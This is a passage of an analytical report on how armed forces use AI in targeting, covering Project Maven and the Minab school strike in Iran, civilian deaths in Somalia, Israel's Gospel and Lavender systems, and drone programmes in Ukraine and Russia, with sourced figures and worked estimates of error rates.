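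The later totals also come from CENTCOM. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, counted nearly 2,000 targets and more than 2,000 munitions in under 100 hours, Israel National News reported. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* gives totals of more than 12,300 targets and more than 13,000 combat flights after a month. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, the 38th day.

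All these totals count targets struck. CENTCOM does not appear to have published how many targets its staff nominated, or how many of those its commanders approved or rejected. The number of separate strikes is also uncertain, since a force may hit one target several times.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that Maven, running Anthropic's Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets at a pace inconceivable five years earlier. The first-day total is weak evidence of that pace. Caine called the attack the culmination of months, and in some cases years, of planning against those targets, so the staff must have prepared much of the list in advance. The average over the other 37 days was about 325 targets a day.

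Maven's clearest effect was to speed up the preparation of target lists. Officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry said that staffs took hours to draw up lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, but several minutes with Maven. Their account appears in *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times.

A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus goes further and says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. That is plausible because most of the work passes through the system, but "supported" could mean that software found the target or only that an officer looked at it on Maven's map. In late November Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had any part in targeting in Iran, though she wanted to know for a fact, according to *US senator wants clarity on AI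 role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from the Iranian outlet Mehr News Agency. Her remark is hard to reconcile with what the officials told Bloomberg, and it suggests that Congress had learned little about the software's role nine months after the war began.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, by the Los Angeles Times's count. Iranian figures range from 155 to 180. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quotes an Iranian-American journalist who objected in March that only sources within the regime had confirmed any number. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that there was still no complete list of the dead.

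The school stood beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) describes the compound as a naval base and found that attackers struck it at about the same time as the school, and again within about two hours. The compound was a real military target, and the planners mistakenly treated the school as part of it.

The American military could have found out that the building was a school. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main database that informs targeting. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff fed it into Maven, and the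 site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

According to a CNN report relayed by Common Dreams, commanders did not want a long delay, so shortly before the attack they bypassed more recent warnings that their database of Iranian targets was badly out of date. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also blamed haste, saying that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first blow had left less time to settle the target list.

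Nobody from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Such a review was not compulsory but had become routine, and the officials could not say whether it would have caught the error. The cuts resemble the early loss of older capabilities that Kuo warns about, although there is no evidence that Hegseth made them because the Pentagon had Maven.

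In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, were war crimes. The findings are not binding. The American government says it does not target civilians, and it has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school.

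### What part AI played at Minab

No public evidence shows that an image detector mistook the school for a barracks, or that Claude generated a false reason to attack it. The false label was years old. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it was probably an ordinary human mistake in wartime.

By September, officials involved in the inquiry were also saying that some CENTCOM staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

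Both accounts can be true. The software may have worked as Palantir designed it to while its users relied on it for a task it was not designed to do. Admiral Crowe defended the Aegis system in similar terms after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. That defence has the same weakness here, because a headquarters needs to know what its software does not check. A rehearsal with a few deliberately outdated targets on the list might have exposed this fault, but a test of Maven's object recognition would not have.

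The officials also did not say whether an algorithm or a person moved the site up to the first day's list. If an algorithm did, it made a bad entry more dangerous, which would be a larger role than Palantir's statement implies.

### Where the investigation stands

CENTCOM opened a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside the command. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the findings in April and that CENTCOM has held it since, according to KEYT. The Pentagon also approved its new targeting doctrine in April, so the drafters probably had little chance to use the findings.

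In July, members of Congress pressed the Pentagon to release the results of its investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Sources disagree about how thorough the investigation was. Officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months, while CNN's sources said that CENTCOM had "locked down" the inquiry before anyone did a detailed analysis.

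In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the Minab school report until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 22 November the Pentagon had still given no cause for the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian article that draws on The Atlantic. The report does not appear to have come out by early December.

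Congress has also had trouble getting information through visits to the region. Three days into the war, Hegseth ordered that no delegation to CENTCOM's region receive support without his personal approval. The Pentagon then refused requests from senators of both parties to visit bases.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

The only long-run comparison of civilian harm before and after Maven concerns Somalia. American special forces at Baledogle airbase received the software in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before that date with the two years after, using records from Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian casualties. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate deaths per strike.

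| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, the second period would have brought

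153 × (25 / 64) ≈ 60 deaths

That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 are due to strikes becoming deadlier. The change in the share of harmful strikes, roughly 9 out of 64 against 32 out of 153, could be chance. A gap that large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

Looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and the extra harm. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, commanders there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration relaxed this standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Maven may have contributed by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the rules.

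The record-keeping also changed. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the figures for part of the second period may reflect different methods. The military's own figures are no more reliable. On 1 April 2018 an American strike near El Buur killed a woman and a child, and US Africa Command announced that no civilians had died. It admitted the two deaths a year later (The Intercept, 2019). As of February 2020, these were still the only civilian casualties it had acknowledged from more than a decade of attacks in Somalia (The Intercept, 2020).

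Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that AI's role is almost impossible to establish while the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it. The figures support the article's narrower finding that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but they don't rule out that it did, since looser rules might have produced an even larger rise without it.

Manson's reporting on how the military chose where to try the software is more troubling. The project's integration lead, Colin Carroll, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than other wars, and Manson writes that the risks of making mistakes there were lower. The first models were right less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on drone footage from there.

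### The vehicle at Barisha

Manson's book describes what the software did in one early strike. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was directed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

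The survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Helicopter fire killed his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, tore off his right arm and damaged his left hand. The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

The software correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify who was in it. A tester scoring Maven on finding vehicles would have counted the detection as a success. Better detection may therefore increase civilian harm if it gives a commander more objects to judge without more information about them. If Barakat's account is correct, the mistake was in the commander's judgement about who was in the vehicle. The unpublished review may explain what else the commander knew.

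### Would more automation have caught the error?

At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-informed decisions. Critics there warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Minab partly supports this warning, since the site passed through a multi-stage review without anyone stopping it. But more time would have helped only if someone had used it to check a recent image of the site.

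The commentator benvanroo draws the opposite lesson in *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, blaming the human intelligence process and comparing Minab to a crash in which a human driver runs a red light and hits a self-driving car. That fairly describes where the error began, but Maven also played a part, because the false entry passed through it and its users trusted it. Lawfare likewise blames a deeply flawed targeting process and argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm. Sceptics quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* counter that technology can't replace professional judgement.

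After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, which gives the automation argument a concrete example. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 20 targets on a list of 1,000 were out of date, and the tool flagged 80% of those and 5% of the rest, it would flag 16 outdated targets and 49 current ones.

- Outdated targets flagged: 0.80 × 20 = 16
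- Sound targets flagged: 0.05 × 980 = 49
- Outdated targets missed: 4

Analysts would need about 33 hours to check the 65 flagged targets at half an hour each, which is little time for removing 16 bad targets. But the tool would need access to the right data, and it could not have found the 2019 note unless someone had connected the system that held it. Staff may also check less once they know the tool exists, making the four bad targets it misses more likely to go unnoticed. So far the only public evidence that the tool works is an unnamed person's statement that it has caught some anomalies.

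### What would show accuracy

The school at Minab was presumably among the 1,000 targets struck on the first day. *CENTCOM ‘Locked Down’ Investigation Into Strikes on Iranian School* (Libertarian Institute, 2026), citing CNN, reports that the assessment after the strike looked only at whether the missiles had hit and destroyed the intended target. By that measure the strike succeeded. If 1% of the campaign's 13,000 targets were misidentified, that would be 130 mistakes, and CENTCOM's total would still be 13,000.

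Measuring accuracy would take other records.

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Targets nominated, rejected and approved | How often people overruled the list, and at which stage |
| Date of the newest image behind each target | How many targets rested on old intelligence |
| What the software found, ranked or only displayed | Which mistakes began with the software |
| What each struck object turned out to be | The share of targets misidentified |
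| The same facts for targets chosen without Maven | Whether Maven does better than the older method |

CENTCOM could estimate how often it misidentifies targets by investigating a random sample instead of every strike. If it checked 299 randomly chosen targets and found no misidentifications, it could rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. The sample has to be random because the overall rate can't be estimated from the cases that reach the newspapers. Some findings would remain uncertain in Iran, where American investigators can't visit the sites.

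The third record in the table may not exist. In early 2024 CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But Airwars reports that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in a specific strike. If that was still true in 2026, CENTCOM could not calculate how often Maven was wrong in Iran, even from its own secret files.

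## How did Israel reorganise to produce targets in large numbers?

Israel began reorganising its military intelligence around target production years before the war in Gaza. In earlier wars against Hamas, the armed Palestinian movement that governed Gaza, the air force had run out of worthwhile targets within days or weeks. Machine-learning systems helped to solve that shortage. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) also changed whom it would strike, who could approve a strike and how many civilians a strike could endanger. Those changes explain much of the death toll that critics often attribute to the software.

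### The shortage of targets

Intelligence officers quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation, said the air force attacked 100 to 200 targets a day in earlier wars. At that rate, it ran out of targets of military value after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. New targets took a long time to prepare. According to The Washington Post, analysts had to confirm each one with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it before it entered the "target bank", a database of precise locations.

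In 2019 the IDF created the Targets Administrative Division, a unit of several hundred officers and soldiers built around AI. Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, later said that the army had at times produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the new machine produced 100 a day. The increase was probably smaller than this comparison suggests, because the figure of 50 seems to describe quiet years or a narrow type of target. Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken over a century to prepare at 50 a year. Neither figure measures how many of the targets were valid.

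Target production was part of a wider concept of war in which units would share data and act on it within minutes. After communication failures in the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israeli intelligence agencies built a single database called "the pool". Later tools gave soldiers in the field direct access to intelligence and live video of the places they were about to enter.

The fullest argument for this approach is a 2021 book, *The Human-Machine Team*, by a "Brigadier General Y.S.". Journalists have identified the writer as Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200, the IDF's signals-intelligence unit, in the same year. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) summarises the book's argument that people are a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The book proposes a machine that would learn the characteristics of known militants, such as frequent changes of phone, and search the rest of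 the population for people who share them. The machine could produce tens of thousands of targets, and people would still decide whether to attack.

### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, mainly recommends buildings and other sites as targets. Hundreds of algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media for signs of military activity. One algorithm looked for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits. Gospel combines the results and produces coordinates. An analyst vets them, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the target bank. A former officer told The Washington Post that the image search reduced a week's work to 30 minutes.

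Abraham's account of Lavender, which assesses people, was published by +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call and relies on six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said the software scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Anyone above a chosen threshold became a potential target. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed person seemed to have gone home.

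The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, mainly to confirm that the target was male, because the military wings have no women. He said the most common error occurred when a suspect had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, which this check could not detect.

Fortune (2024) could not verify these claims. The IDF denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, and said Lavender is "simply a database", according to The Conversation. The IDF says analysts must examine every target independently. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

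The denial that any such system exists is hard to accept, because the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. He said his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, and stressed that people made the final decisions. The Washington Post's sources also described the scoring. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two sides largely agree on what the tools do, so the main dispute is over how officers used the results.

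The best evidence on how officers checked targets comes from a New York Times team that interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reports that checks varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed a suspect only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF denies that this was policy and says superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The Washington Post reports that vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours, and Opinio Juris describes a later review in which lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected targets. The 20-second figure is therefore probably what some officers spent on junior suspects at one stage, not an average for the whole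 IDF.

### What the 10% figure measured

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged. They judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers use the list without checking the evidence behind each name. The check tested Lavender under the conditions in which it was used, and a sample of 300 would give a margin of error of only three or four percentage points.

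But the army tested the system against its own intelligence, which may have contained the same mistakes. Affiliation is also a loose standard, because Hamas ran a government as well as a military wing. One source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants.

The result also held only for the threshold in force at the time. Officers lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets, and one said the system then began to flag police and civil defence workers. Suppose, hypothetically, that Lavender flags 20,000 people at a high threshold and 10% are errors. If officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people, of whom 30% are errors, the overall error rate rises to about 19%.

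- Errors at the high threshold: 0.10 × 20,000 = 2,000
- Errors among the people added: 0.30 × 17,000 = 5,100
- Overall error rate: 7,100 / 37,000 ≈ 19%

The error rate has nearly doubled without any change to the software. Taking 10% of 37,000 therefore does not show that Lavender wrongly flagged 3,700 people. The number of people on the list whom the IDF attacked is also unknown.

### Changes to rules and authority

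At 1 p.m. on 7 October, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel, the military leadership issued an order that gave officers much more freedom to strike. A senior officer told Kingsley that the leadership believed Israel's existence was at risk and feared a second invasion from Lebanon. The table lists this order with other changes that Kingsley and The Washington Post describe.

| | Before the war | First weeks of the war |
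|---|---|---|
| Main human targets | Senior commanders | Every member of the military wings |
| Civilians an officer could risk | Often none, sometimes five, rarely ten or more | Up to 20 |
| Approval | Less freedom for mid-ranking officers | Mid-ranking officers, except near sensitive sites such as schools |
| Human intelligence needed to support a Lavender result | Two pieces | One, and in some cases none |
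| Small warning strikes on roofs | Standard for some types of target | Optional and rare |

On 8 October the high command also ordered that all strikes together could endanger no more than 500 civilians a day. It removed the limit two days later.

The army measured its intelligence staff by output. A member of the targets division told +972 Magazine that people in his unit felt judged by how many targets they generated. Five officers told Kingsley that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. One of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 people to a home-tracking system on his own initiative because attacks had slowed.

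The 20-second reviews were partly a choice, since the length of the list did not require them. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre. In 12-hour shifts, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 people listed in a little over ten days. This is only a rough estimate, because they also had other targets to vet.

### How much did the software explain?

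By the IDF's figures, it struck 2,687 targets in the first five days of the war, or about 537 a day. By 10 November the total had reached 15,000, an average of about 410 a day over the next 30 days. The bombing was therefore fastest before officers received general permission to rely on Lavender. Half of the early targets were what the army calls "power targets", mostly high-rises and public buildings. Sources told +972 Magazine that the army attacked these to pressure civilians, while the IDF said they contained Hamas assets.

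AI had probably helped to fill the target bank before the war, so it may have contributed to the first days of the campaign. Its clearest effect came later, once the air force had used up much of the bank. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that this happened within days. In earlier wars the air force would then have run short of targets, but this time automated systems supplied new ones, and the campaign continued at three times the daily rate of 2021.

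The rules for strikes affected how many people each one killed more than Lavender did. In 2014 the IDF attacked the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, after telephoning neighbours and firing a warning shot at the roof, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting, and the strike killed him and 20 of his relatives. The IDF had known who he was for years, so it did not need Lavender to identify him.

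Accurate software did not prevent heavy civilian losses either. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* reports that engineers improved an older tool to help find Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, in late October 2023. The strike that killed him also killed at least 125 other people, by Airwars's estimate.

The software and the rules also increased each other's effect. Israel had not routinely tracked junior fighters before the war, so an order to attack all of them would have been hard to carry out without automation. Under the old rules, the air force would have had little use for a list of 37,000 mostly junior suspects. Nobody has enough data to determine how many deaths each caused.

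Another, much cruder model may have done more direct harm than Lavender's errors. Officers often estimated how many civilians were in a building by multiplying its pre-war population by the share of the neighbourhood's mobile phones still in use, which assumed that its residents had left at the same rate as their neighbours. If 20% of the phones were still active, a house with 16 pre-war residents would seem to hold about three people. In November 2023 Israel bombed such a house in Gaza City, where 52 members of the Malaka family were sheltering, killing at least 42 people by the survivors' count.

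The model's weaknesses were predictable. Human Rights Watch (2024) notes that Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, so many people could not charge their phones. From November, American special operations officers repeatedly warned the IDF that the model's estimates were badly wrong. Yet the IDF rarely counted the civilians its strikes had killed, so it could not calculate the model's error rate even after thousands of uses.

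The IDF argues that its tools have reduced civilian harm by making intelligence more accurate. That may be true of particular strikes, but the IDF has not published the figures needed to check. It did tighten its rules from 5 November 2023, requiring officers to get special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in most strikes on junior militants. By late January they needed it for nearly all such deadly strikes.

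### Did data science weaken the warning before 7 October?

Sariel predicted in his book that AI could replace 80% of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years. The Washington Post reports that under him and other leaders, Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists and removed several managers who seemed resistant to AI. By October 2023, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier.

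Two former senior commanders told the newspaper that this was a significant reason for the surprise. In the older "culture of warning", a junior analyst could bypass a superior to alert senior commanders. In 2023 an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time. An internal audit had found that some of the Arabic software missed important slang.

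The main evidence against this explanation is that Israel had warnings. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for an American defence research institute, describes how Israel obtained a 40-page Hamas attack plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", more than a year in advance. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 reported that Hamas was training to carry out such an attack, but a senior intelligence officer dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Border sentries reported rehearsals almost daily. Political and military leaders ignored these warnings because they believed that Hamas was neither able nor willing to start a major war. Israeli leaders had made a similar mistake about Egypt and Syria in 1973, long before data science could have been a cause.

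From 2021 Unit 8200 also stopped monitoring Gaza at night and at weekends, and the IDF closed its unit for Arabic social media. Such early cuts to older capabilities fit Kuo's theory of harmful innovation, but Hanauer and Connell attribute them largely to a decision to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank.

The evidence that the turn to data science caused the surprise is therefore weak. More Arabic specialists would probably have produced more warnings, but commanders were already dismissing the ones they received. The reorganisation more plausibly made dissent easier to ignore, though much of the evidence comes from former officers who disliked the changes. The emphasis on targets may also have given leaders false confidence. Hanauer and Connell note that much of Israel's intelligence on Gaza concerned tunnels, bases and launch sites, which showed the air force where to strike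 but revealed little about what Hamas intended.

### Inquiries in 2025 and 2026

The official findings support both explanations but give more weight to the leaders' false beliefs. After the army and the domestic security service finished their inquiries in early 2025, The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* listed overreliance on technology among the causes. An expert committee appointed by Eyal Zamir, the new chief of staff, later found that the IDF had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" but failed to act on it, according to TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*.

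Zamir also asked Roni Numa, a retired general, to investigate the handling of Jericho Wall. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Numa criticised the reliance on technology in July 2026. He was astonished that serious people in some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners. But according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, his team's preliminary view was that the army had misinterpreted its information rather than lacked it. The belief that Hamas was deterred had lasted through the terms of three chiefs of staff, and reports of a plan to break through the border defences dated from 2016 and 2017. The problem therefore began well before Sariel took over Unit 8200.

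The IDF concluded its investigations into 7 October on 4 October 2026. JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026) reports that Zamir, the IDF chief, wants a larger army, a strategy built around readiness for surprise attack, and a culture that does not suppress criticism. He did not announce that the IDF would give up AI targeting.

The IDF plans to examine the war as a whole in 2027. There is still no independent state commission of inquiry. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports that critics fear evidence will disappear during the delay. The government prefers a panel whose mandate it would set itself, according to *Israeli army chief, air force commanders acknowledge October 2023 failure* (Khalil, 2026). No inquiry appears to have published an error rate for Gospel or Lavender.

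## How have Ukraine, Russia, China and European NATO members gone about it?

Ukraine and Russia film much of what their drones do, so they have more evidence than most armed forces about whether their equipment works, but they also have reasons to interpret it favorably. China has not fought a major war since 1979 and learns largely by studying other countries' wars. European members of NATO have bought or borrowed systems that others developed, and some have written rules for checking them.

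### Ukraine: Delta, Brave1 and a new branch

Delta is Ukraine's battle-management system, a shared digital map that combines reports from drones, satellites, cameras and reconnaissance units. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes several programs that work with it. Vezha streams and analyses drone video, Avengers searches the video for Russian equipment, and Mission Control helps crews plan flights and avoid friendly fire.

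Ukrainian troops had used the Delta combat system for years before a 2025 order gave its wide use a legal basis, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*. In early 2026 Mission Control replaced two paper reporting forms, so commanders from company level to the General Staff can now see data on drone missions in one place. Confirmed drone strikes reached 200,218 in June 2026, nearly double the January figure, according to the ministry in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*.

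There is less evidence about the AI itself. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) reports that Delta's software detects equipment in 2.2 seconds on average, with 70% accuracy. No false-alarm rate appears to be public. The ministry cites an independent assessment of Delta after it added Avengers, but it covered cybersecurity rather than detection accuracy.

Ukrainian units often get new equipment through Brave1, a government body that connects developers with the military. In its online shop, they can buy directly from manufacturers and leave reviews. By late April, the shop and the points scheme behind it had supplied 181,000 items in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). Crews who dislike a drone can order a different one, which American submariners in 1942 could not do with their torpedoes.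 But crews can only report the faults they notice, and they may never learn that software made them overlook a target.

In 2024 Ukraine also created a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, with its own commander. The branch's elite units reinforce the most important parts of the front. As they grew, they took many of the best pilots from the ground brigades, weakening those brigades at least for a time, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026).

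### Points for filmed strikes

Ukraine's best-known way of measuring results is a scheme that awards units points for strikes. A crew films a strike and submits at least two videos, and analysts in Kyiv decide whether the target was hit or destroyed. Units exchange the points for equipment in the Brave1 shop. In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*.

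The ministry changes these values as the war changes. When Russia pulled its vehicles back and sent small groups of infantry forward, the ministry raised the reward for killing a soldier from 2 points to 6, and later to 12. The point values therefore serve partly as doctrine, because they direct crews towards the targets the ministry considers most important. Officials can also revise them much faster than a manual.

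Rewarding units for recorded strikes also changes how they behave. One soldier complained to the BBC that units argued over who had made a hit and attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Such attacks use up drones and add strikes to the record without hurting the enemy.

A larger dispute is whether the points draw crews away from targets deeper behind the front. In Gusev's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*, the commander Ryan O'Leary argues that points for hitting infantry gave units false incentives, and that Ukraine was losing the ability to strike deeper. Robert Brovdi, who leads the Unmanned Systems Forces, blames a lack of resources. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a unit short of long-range drones would attack nearby infantry regardless of the points. But the ministry seems to have accepted part of the criticism, since it announced in January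 2026 that points would also depend on the range of the strike, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026).

Strike totals are also a poor guide to which equipment is best. Suppose one type of drone makes 100 confirmed hits in 200 flights and another makes 120 in 500. The second earns more points, although its success rate is 24% and the first's is 50%. Mission Control records missions as well as hits, so Ukraine may be able to calculate success rates, but it publishes hits rather than rates. Units with plenty of surveillance drones can also prove more of their strikes, which earns them more drones.

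### Russia: testing in combat, then spreading what works

Russia turned to small, practical software after a more ambitious system failed. Its tactical command network went into production in 2018 but had unreliable links and weak resistance to jamming, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. A simpler tool called Glaz/Groza, whose developer is unknown, lets a drone operator mark a target with one click and calculates firing data for artillery. It cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes, and the army now teaches it at an artillery academy. CSIS judges that Russia often trails Ukraine in invention but quickly spreads whatever proves useful.

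Since 2025 the Russian defence ministry has collected drone footage in a database that links each video to its pilot's identity number. The number identifies the pilot but doesn't show whether a burning vehicle was a decoy, so CSIS goes too far when it writes that this link eliminates opportunities to falsify results.

Rubicon, a drone centre that the defence minister founded in August 2024, does much of the work of turning such lessons into doctrine. Its combat detachments try out new equipment and tactics, report directly to manufacturers, and train crews from ordinary units. Rubicon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later. To grow, it lowered its standards and took crews from regiments and brigades. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects the loss of these crews to weaken those units' reconnaissance and fire support. Kuo's theory predicts this kind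 of harm, though Russia is reassigning drone crews more than it is abolishing an older way of fighting.

Rubicon helped Russia retake the ground Ukraine had seized in Kursk. But Russia's new drone units and methods produced no decisive breakthrough in 2025, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026).

Russia has also tested autonomy in combat. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has probably fielded a drone, the V2U, that selects its own targets. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the parts an operator would need to control them. Russia has kept using and revising the drone despite civilian casualties. Its engineers can learn from these flights, but much of the harm from the drone's errors falls on Ukrainian civilians.

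### The Lancet and its 77.7% hit rate

The Lancet is a loitering munition, a small drone that waits in the air for a target and dives into it. Its maker, ZALA, has redesigned it repeatedly during the war. In late 2023, videos from Lancets began to show the words "target locked" and a box that followed the target. In a video published in January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris.

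Soon afterwards the box and the words disappeared from new videos. The journalist David Hambling concluded that Russia had introduced the software too early and withdrawn it. Specialists quoted in Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* found this plausible, though outsiders cannot confirm it. SOFX's *Advancements in autonomous warfare show Russian kamikaze drone targeting with AI* reports that a refined version later appeared that displayed the type of vehicle. Militarnyi's *Russia Deploys Updated Lancet Strike Drone in Ukraine* reports that the 2025 Lancet has a new antenna, a stronger warhead and a modified video transmitter.

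If Hambling is right, Russia withdrew a faulty function within months, while the US Navy took a year and a half to disconnect its magnetic exploder. Russia had an advantage because a Lancet's camera films the dive almost to the end, whereas a submarine captain could not watch his torpedo.

The claim that Lancets hit their targets 77.7% of the time comes from LostArmour, a website that Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine* calls pro-Russian. www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025) gives most of the underlying figures.

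| Result | Lancets | Share of launches |
|---|---|---|
| Target destroyed | 738 | 26% |
| Target damaged | 1,444 | 51% |
| No confirmed result | 417 | 15% |
| Remainder, presumably misses | 207 | 7% |
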